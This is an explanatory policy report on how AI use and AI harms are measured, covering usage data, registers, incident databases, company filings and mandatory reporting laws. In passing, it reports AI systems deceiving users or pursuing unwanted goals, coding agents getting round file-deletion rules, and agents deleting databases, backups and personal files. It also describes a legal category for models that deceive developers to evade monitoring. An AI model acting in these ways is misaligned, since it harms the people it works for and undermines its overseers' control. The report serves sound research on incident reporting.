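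Classification adds further error. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) labels messages with a prompt that asks a model whether the user's last message seems related to employment. The prompt gives "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message unrelated to work, but a pharmacist might type that on behalf of a customer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, compared its classifiers' labels with labels that people assigned by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was a good 0.82 for whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters, but 0.55 for whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. Only about a third of the conversations that the classifier labelled "expressing" were labelled correctly.

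OpenAI publishes similar data on ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026, but only from accounts that individuals usually manage themselves, including the free accounts that payment records miss. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which covers business customers separately, Codex produced 64 per cent of those customers' combined ChatGPT and Codex output in June. A regulator worried about agents acting with little supervision would find almost nothing about them in the individual data.

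Neither company can see its competitors' customers. Anthropic's figures on business traffic also cover only requests that reach it directly, which leaves out firms that buy Claude through another company's cloud service. The logs usually don't show what kind of organisation was using the system or what happened next. In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) measured task success by asking Claude to judge the transcript. A conversation in which a tenant thanks Claude for wrong legal advice may therefore count as a success, even if the tenant follows the advice and loses their home.

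Outside researchers could test some of these judgements if suppliers gave them access to usage data. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot that year in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in over half of its sample, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

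The researchers saw only categories and percentages, not the conversations, and a badly phrased question could put conversations in the wrong category without anybody noticing. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic could not veto inconvenient findings, but it chose the three teams and altered or removed some categories that described ways round its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of conversations in each study.

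### Public registers

A public register names particular systems and the bodies responsible for them, which payment indexes and usage reports do not. American federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, with exemptions for defence and intelligence work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the lists in December 2023. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 uses, but that total included planned uses, so it was not a count of deployments. Fifteen of the 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two agencies had included systems that they later decided were not AI.

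Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. Ministers made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the public register had held only 33 records that January. A 2023 National Audit Office survey had found that 32 of 87 government bodies were using AI. The two numbers need not match, because the Standard covers only tools that affect decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. Even so, the register was almost certainly missing many tools, and a citizen could not tell from it whether a department had no such tools or had not filled in the form.

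The US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,000 entries at the end of 2024. The agency adds a device after authorising it for sale, usually because the public summary of the decision mentions AI, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. Selection happens when a manufacturer applies for authorisation, so the list will normally omit software that a hospital writes for its own wards, or a tool that transcribes consultations and falls outside the rules for devices. The list is a good guide to what doctors are allowed to buy, but it doesn't show whether a device is used in hundreds of hospitals or none.

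The European Union's AI Act will require companies to enter high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, in an EU database. Registration was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, on which registration depends, to as late as December 2027. Entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. In most other cases, the company that makes a system will judge for itself whether the system counts as high-risk.

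New York State has tried the same approach for job losses. Since March 2025, the form on which larger employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason. Employers who tick yes must name the technology, such as AI. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked the box. If every answer was honest, AI probably caused layoffs at fewer than 2 per cent of companies filing notices. But the answer is largely voluntary even though the form is mandatory, because the employer decides what counts as a reason, and admitting to replacing staff with software could bring bad publicity and a dispute with a union.

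### Joining one record to another

Linking two records about the same firms or people can show what neither shows alone. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's payment records for 21,559 American firms to employment histories that the company Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter only after it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, which excluded one-off experiments.

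Firms that spent the most on AI per employee increased their headcount by about 10 per cent in the two years after adoption, while light spenders showed no detectable change. The linked records also show that adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought any AI. In a simple comparison with firms that never adopted, growth that was already under way would have looked like an effect of AI, so Kharazian and colleagues compared adopters with firms that adopted later. Their results apply only to Ramp's customers.

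Denmark gives every resident a personal identification number that appears in its tax, employment and education records. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 occupations that ChatGPT was likely to affect, including journalists, teachers and software developers. About 18,000 of the 100,000 people invited to the first round answered, and the economists used the identification numbers to link their answers to the official registers.

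The registers showed that people who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than colleagues in the same occupation even before its release. Someone with only the survey might have concluded that using ChatGPT raised their pay. In a later study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded working hours, although many users reported saving time.

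Linking records in this way needs a legal basis as well as an identification number. Danish law lets researchers use personal data without each person's consent for studies of significant public importance, as long as nobody uses the data for anything else. Statistics Denmark replaces the identification numbers with codes, admits only researchers from approved institutions and lets them take out only aggregated results. Countries that keep tax, employment and survey records under separate laws would need new agreements or legislation to do the same.

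The registers also cover the roughly 82,000 people who did not respond to the Danish survey, so researchers can check whether they differed in age, pay or occupation from those who did. Researchers still depend on the workers who chose to answer for data on ChatGPT use, because no Danish register records it.

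## Which AI failures reach incident databases, and which do not?

Spending records and usage logs help measure how much people use AI, but they rarely show who is harmed, so governments use incident databases for that. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that central banks and intergovernmental organisations now rely on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor founded.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

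Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harmful event must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. In an invented example, a letting agent rejects a woman's application to rent a flat because its screening software has confused her with a namesake who has an eviction on record.

Somebody has to detect the harm. The woman knows that she did not get the flat, but neither did most of the other applicants, so she may suspect nothing. If she finds out about the mix-up, she may blame a careless clerk instead of the software. There must also be a record of the case, such as the software's score or a letter of complaint, and the agent may delete unsuccessful applications within months. Somebody must then give the record to a person who will report it, perhaps a journalist. The database's contributors must find the report,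 which is unlikely if the only article appeared in a local paper that none of them read. Finally, the report must fall within the database's scope, and an editor could decide that a program for matching names is not AI.

Each pass rate is the share of the remaining cases that pass that filter, and multiplying the six rates gives the reporting probability. The table applies invented rates to two kinds of harm that each happen 10,000 times a year: wrongful refusals like this one, and robotaxi collisions that injure someone.

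| Filter | Collisions: pass rate | Collisions left | Refusals: pass rate | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 9,000 | 25% | 500 |
| Recording | 90% | 8,100 | 40% | 200 |
| Disclosure | 50% | 4,050 | 10% | 20 |
| Capture | 60% | 2,430 | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | 100% | 2,430 | 80% | 8 |

The reporting probability is about 24 per cent for collisions and 0.08 per cent for refusals. The database therefore holds about 300 collisions for every refusal, although the two harms are equally common. Several filters can together remove most cases even if none is very strict. For example, six filters that each let through 70 per cent of cases would together stop 88 per cent.

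Database operators control only capture and scope. If they found and accepted every published report, the database would hold 4,050 collisions and 20 refusals, still a ratio of about 200 to one. Changes outside the database can reveal more of the hidden harm. Suppose letting agents had to tell applicants when software caused a refusal, and every wrongly refused applicant then recognised the error. Detection and attribution would rise to 100 per cent, and the database would hold 160 refusals instead of eight.

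Mengesha and colleagues use real and typical cases to rank how likely AI failures are to reach incident databases. The most likely are sudden, dramatic and plainly caused by AI, and happen to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and leads the company to issue a statement, and a fatal autonomous vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance. The least likely is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to pursue the lender, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anybody having named the pattern. This ranking is a reasoned judgement, and measuring it would require a list of the cases that the databases missed.

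### How the two main databases work

By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors come across an article about an AI failure and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts or search foreign-language news with translation tools. They can also submit court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors then check each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident number.

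The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, starts from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AIM takes the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. An article about a benefit wrongly stopped by "the computer", with no mention of AI, will probably not get such a tag. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles the same way, and each event takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes the title, summary and type of harm from three articles, favouring highly ranked news outlets. AIM has worked this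 way since November 2024, and the OECD is applying the method to older entries.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the reports | Volunteers and editors | An automated news feed |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Count as incidents | Count as hazards |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Later size | Numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,672 entries in early December 2026 |

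The databases treat near misses differently, so they count different events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the AIID's additions from February to April. In one case, a sepsis alert, reportedly generated by AI, prompted staff to give a dialysis patient fluids that might have been dangerous, until a clinician intervened. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard if the patient came to no harm.

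AIM has grown by roughly 24 entries a day since the spring, about 15 times as fast as the AIID, but many of its entries repeat events it already lists. AIM adds articles to an event for four days after the event begins, and the OECD warns that the system is likely to misfile later articles as a new event. Newspapers often cover a case again much later. If a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in June and the company settles the following January, one death could produce three entries. A language model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match, but some duplicates remain.

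Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The AIID returned only 12 matches, but six were individual cases, so the much smaller database held more distinct events. The AIM search used preset filters that may have excluded some relevant cases. The ratio of 77 to three is unlikely to hold for other kinds of harm, because deaths linked to chatbots lead to lawsuits and long feature articles.

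The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) also logs warnings as hazards. Its entries from early December 2026 included an investor's warning that unregulated AI could cause human extinction, and a cryptocurrency exchange's $10 million fund to protect encryption against AI. Two entries dated a day apart describe one or more speeches by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about Russian disinformation, and one of them misspells her name. AIM's labels can also depart from the OECD's own definitions. When bank staff in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated pictures, AIM classified the event as an incident, although its explanation notes that the man narrowly avoided the loss.

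AIM therefore contains far fewer distinct harmful events than entries. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked each AIM entry for actual harm, merged duplicates and matched the rest against the AIID and a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. This left 6,129 incidents that only AIM had recorded up to early September 2026, although AIM already held more than 14,500 entries that spring. The same screening left 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, so the automated feed still added many cases that human contributors had missed.

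### Whose failures get in

Much of what the AI Incident Database (AIID) contains depends on what a few people read. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, reported that the database held 657 incidents in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, had submitted 149 of them, and four named people had supplied about half the total. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found the same pattern in *From Incidents to Insights*. By March 2025, the database had grown to 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. A handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors.

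In 2026, one editor's search changed where AI harm appeared to occur. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in the August *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake videos around the country's election prompted a search of local news, which was then extended to earlier coverage. Most of the cases involved AI-generated or manipulated images of politicians and voters, and some dated from the previous year. Local outlets had already reported them, so the AIID had missed them at the capture stage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Other small countries probably have similar cases that nobody has looked for.

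Earlier in 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites and found deepfake ads from Croatia and Bulgaria that were up to three years old. The ads used the faces of local footballers and doctors to sell medical products, so international newspapers had little reason to cover them. Atherton told TIME that the world's reporting is only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

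Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9 per cent of the 905 incidents then in the AIAAIC Repository concerned the United States alone, compared with 6.5 per cent for Britain, 5.9 per cent for China and 2.3 per cent for India. Some of that gap is real, because many AI products appeared in the United States first. But the eight outlets that supplied the most reports to the AIID, led by *The Guardian* with 143, all publish in English, and most of them are American.

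Companies that attract reporters are also over-represented. Tesla led the AIID's list of deployers in May 2024 with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28, while Amazon had 21 and the robotaxi company Cruise had 12. Cruise had 950 cars when it recalled their software after an October 2023 accident, whereas Amazon uses AI in its shop, its warehouses and its voice assistant. Cruise's cars may well have caused more harm per use than Amazon's systems, but they also failed on public streets in front of witnesses.

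Reporters' interests also shift over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share can fall even if the harm has not become rarer. If AIM recorded 100 privacy cases every month while its monthly total rose from 1,000 to 2,000, the share for privacy would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

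Researchers who look beyond the news find different failures. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that news outlets favour novel, emotional stories with measurable harm, and so miss technical failures in which nobody dies. They collected more than 183,000 posts on X that included screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system seemed to pursue a goal its user did not want, deceive the user, or do something similar. In some of them, coding agents got round rules against deleting files.

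Over a similar length of time, from February to July 2026, the AIID added 257 incidents of all kinds. The two totals suggest that the AIID's sources rarely cover this kind of failure, but they do not show how many such cases it missed, because they are based on different definitions. Posts on X are also self-selected, since they come from people who noticed the behaviour, thought it worth sharing and had an account on a site popular with software developers. If a nurse's scheduling assistant ignored an instruction, the failure would probably not appear in either collection.

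### What companies' own filings leave out

Companies learn of some failures that journalists never hear about, so their disclosures could in principle fill the gaps. US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so these filings carry more legal weight than a press release.

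Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks mentioned in the filings into the same 24 types, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, the researchers checked whether it had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

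| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The gaps in disclosure were widest for harms to the public at large. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67 per cent of incidents where a system failed, made errors or suffered an attack, but in only 4 of 169 incidents of harm to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that its parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed to investors. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

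Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to whether anyone can make the company pay for the harm. Tesla, which faces lawsuits and recalls over crashes, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 per cent of its incidents. A reader who loses a newspaper because of a search algorithm normally has no claim against anyone. The explanation also fits fraud, where companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 42 per cent of cases. Many of these cases involved deepfake advertisements on social media, where the victims bear the loss and the law largely shields the platform.

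The 50 per cent figure for incidents with some disclosure is generous, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate results counts as covering any later error. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 per cent), although all 1,901 were already public. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but companies added many warnings about AI after the release of ChatGPT, which would produce such a fall even if they had become no more open about actual failures.

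The comparison also starts from cases that had already reached a news-based database, so it cannot find failures that neither journalists nor companies reported. Filings and news reports seem to miss similar failures, since both cover car crashes well and slow harm to large groups badly. Adding company filings to a news database would therefore do little for the harms that are hardest to see. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC and so fall outside the filings. OpenAI, which is privately owned, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

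### What a biased collection can still tell an official

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, say that the AIID aims to make failures like those it records less likely. Its editors do not defend it as a count of failures. They modelled it partly on the cybersecurity catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gives each known flaw a standard number so that everybody can refer to the same one. An engineer who finds a relevant entry can check for the same fault however often it has happened.

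In four separate reports that the AIID added for February to April 2026, AI agents deleted a company's production database, another organisation's infrastructure along with its backups, a user's entire drive, and a folder holding 15 years of family photographs. Four reports are enough to persuade an IT manager to stop agents from deleting backups. Atherton pointed out the rise in such cases at the time, so the database also gave early warning of a new kind of failure. Paeth and colleagues record near misses and "issues", meaning systems that could cause harm but have not yet done so, partly to provide such warnings.

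Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original goal, because news reports seldom explain why a system failed. Official responses from the companies involved might supply the missing detail, and the editors have tagged these since 2023, but by March 2025 only 48 of 962 incidents had one. Richards and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Macrae, which identified 24 sources of risk in the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published their findings. Richards and colleagues suggest using the AIID to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. In its records, large technology companies often gave little or no formal response, even when they had both built and deployed the system.

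Incident databases also give poor early warning of slow harms. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, when the harm ended, or whether to record one incident or one for each family. By the time there was enough reporting to create an entry, it was too late for a warning to help most of those families.

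Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, argue that so many incidents go unreported that a database's count can serve as a minimum for the true number, even if it contains some duplicates. For rare and well-covered harms, that is safe only after somebody has cleaned the data. For the chatbot cases in AIM, the minimum for 2025 was three, not 77. Editors also accept alleged harms, so some entries may turn out to be wrong. Even a correct minimum can be far too low to plan with, as eight recorded refusals out of 10,000 would be.

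Comparing the sizes of categories is much riskier, because some harms are easier to notice than others. A fraud victim can see that the money has gone, but applicants usually cannot tell that software has scored them. Among the AIID's additions for May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and five under employment, pricing and profiling. A ministry that split its budget in those proportions would spend more than five times as much on scams. Comparisons between countries or companies have the same problem.

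Counts over time are also unreliable because the effort put into collecting reports changes. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in the AIID's reports in 2022 to data collection, not to fewer failures. Our World in Data nevertheless republishes the counts as a worldwide statistic, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, noting that they probably understate the true number and that earlier years' totals may still change.

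Finding no cases in an incident database is weak evidence that a system is safe. A housing regulator who searched for tenant-screening software and found eight wrongful refusals would at least know that the problem existed. But if no contributor to the database read the newspapers in the regulator's country, the same search would find no cases from that country, even if the software had wrongly turned away many applicants there.

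## Does making reports compulsory fix under-reporting?

A legal duty to report removes a company's choice about whether to disclose a failure, but it cannot produce reports of failures that nobody noticed, so its effect depends on the kind of harm. In the invented example, robotaxi collisions and wrongful refusals by letting agents each happen 10,000 times a year. If the law made everyone with a record of such a case send it to a regulator, the regulator would learn of 8,100 collisions and 160 refusals, compared with 2,430 and eight in the news-based database. Known refusals would rise twentyfold, but more than 98 per cent of all refusals would still be hidden.

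### What older systems lose

Medicine has measured under-reporting for longer than most fields. In many countries, doctors can choose whether to report suspected side effects of drugs to a national agency. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions go unreported. In the median study, 94 per cent went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. For specific serious reactions, the median was still 85 per cent.

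A range that wide makes the reports a poor basis for comparing two products. If two drugs at opposite ends of it each harmed 1,000 people, the agency would receive 180 reports about one and 20 about the other.

American law requires medical device manufacturers to file incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, cites an estimate that these mandatory reports make up 90 per cent of those in the Food and Drug Administration's central database. The agency clearly depends on compulsory reporting, but the estimate doesn't measure the share of device failures that manufacturers hear about.

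The loss may be worse for AI-enabled devices. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, examined the agency's reports on about 950 such devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. When a pump breaks, it stops and a nurse notices. A program that reads scans may become less accurate after the hospital buys a new scanner, but it will keep giving answers, and no single wrong answer will necessarily look like a device failure.

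Aviation has reached a high reporting rate under a mostly voluntary system. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. A bird strike is sudden and often leaves a mark, and pilots, mechanics and airport staff can all report the same strike. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting channel. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent.

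The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the aviation scheme that AI policy papers most often cite as a model, collects confidential reports of near misses and hazards. It has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA, which runs it, warns that because reports are voluntary, their number gives only a lower bound on how often a problem occurs. Filing a report also gives pilots some protection from penalties, so a pilot who has broken a rule has more reason to report than one who saw someone else break it.

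### The American crash-reporting order

The closest thing to large-scale compulsory reporting of AI incidents is the Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. The order covers a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

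NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, effective 16 June. Its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, sets out the current rules.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag opening, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
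| Lesser property damage | Report the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | No report |

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report it when another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does little damage. Monthly crash counts from before and after the change follow different rules, so a drop at that point would not show that the vehicles had become safer.

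The order named 106 companies in May 2026. NHTSA expected them to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems, although millions of vehicles have Level 2 and driverless fleets are far smaller. Automated driving systems have the higher count partly because their reporting rules are stricter. Nearly half of their expected reports concern less serious crashes that Level 2 manufacturers need not report.

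Much of the rest depends on what each company knows. A robotaxi operator owns its cars, equips them with sensors and learns of a collision almost at once. A Level 2 car usually belongs to a private driver, and its manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the driver complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good telematics, the equipment that sends data from a car to its maker, may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes and both obey the law. If one learns of 95 through its cars and the other learns of 20 through insurance claims, the public data will make the first look almost five times as dangerous.

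Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 driver-assistance system, was involved in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In its report on the two crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) listed manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes among the safety issues. It found that the telematics programmes Ford used to evaluate the system did not transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag opening. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* reports that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators phoned a month afterwards.

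The five-day deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include rumours, lawsuits and news stories that the company has not verified, but it does not require the company to look for crashes. A manufacturer that collects less data therefore has less to report. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and said it also checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

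### What miles add

Calculating a crash rate requires a measure of exposure, usually distance driven, as well as a complete list of crashes. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026, commenters asked the agency to collect mileage, but it declined because it uses its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects and did not design it for comparing companies.

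The order seems to work well enough for that purpose. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026, after NHTSA identified 16 crashes of Avride's vehicles in Dallas and Austin. In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes without yielding. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. NHTSA could ask for the mileage during the investigation, but the public cannot check the claim from the crash reports.

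Some driverless operators do publish their mileage, so their crash rates can be calculated. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, used the crash reports Waymo had filed under the order to study 7.14 million miles without a driver, up to October 2023. It found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo figure rests on only about four crashes, so one or two more would have changed it considerably. The team later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

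Human drivers do not report all their crashes either. NHTSA's economists have estimated that the police never hear of about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property. If police records show two injury crashes per million miles, the true rate is about three. Comparing a fleet's compulsory reports with raw police records would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

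No such rate is available for Level 2 systems. Calculating one would require data on the miles driven with the system switched on and the type of road, because drivers use these systems heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

### The AI-specific duties

Laws written for AI in general cover fewer events than the crash order does. Mengesha and colleagues call these laws narrow and fragmented. The main ones are two articles of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

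| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice with the high-risk rules: December 2027 and August 2028 |
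| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Developers of the most advanced models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers of the most advanced models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | 2027 |

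In May 2026 the Council and the Parliament postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it will apply to few systems before then.

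California's definition is narrower than its name suggests and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Loss of control over a model is reportable on the same condition. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the fourth can occur before anybody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer makes the initial judgement of whether the increase was material. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before the legislature adopted California's wording.

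Most of the harms already in the incident databases fall outside these laws. An AI agent wiping a company's backups would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody died. The letting agent's software might breach fundamental rights, but the EU duty would apply only if the law classed the software as high-risk and somebody established that it was at fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the EU definition is based mainly on harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses.

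China has a different kind of reporting duty. Wei and Heim include China among the jurisdictions with reporting mandates because, since August 2023, it has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems and to report illegal content to the government. Counts of illegal content reflect what the state forbids, which only partly overlaps with what harms people.

Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Under the AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an anonymised, aggregate summary each year. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades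 countries' AI governance, scores the existence of a reporting duty separately from published records of specific incidents that officials have handled. This distinction is useful because a lack of reports under a law may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that companies read the definition of an incident narrowly.

NHTSA, by contrast, publishes its crash reports every month, so outsiders can notice when one company's numbers look odd. But companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential, including the narrative of how the crash happened. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as business secrets.

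### How companies respond to a duty

Vague rules make it easier for companies to evade reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers responded to earlier NHTSA requests for documents on safety defects, when the rules were unclear about what they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave misleading answers, or said that a problem had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled vehicles for the fault it had denied.

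Companies can avoid reporting incidents that a precisely worded rule leaves out. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In a 2023 study that Wei and Heim discuss, Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in the states that closed this loophole.

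The same study offers the best evidence that compulsory reporting does more than add records to a database. Where states made companies report breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because firms became more careful knowing they would have to report. These complaints are voluntary, so part of the fall could reflect a change in who complains. The fall is still a better result than an increase in recorded incidents, because the purpose of reporting is to reduce incidents.

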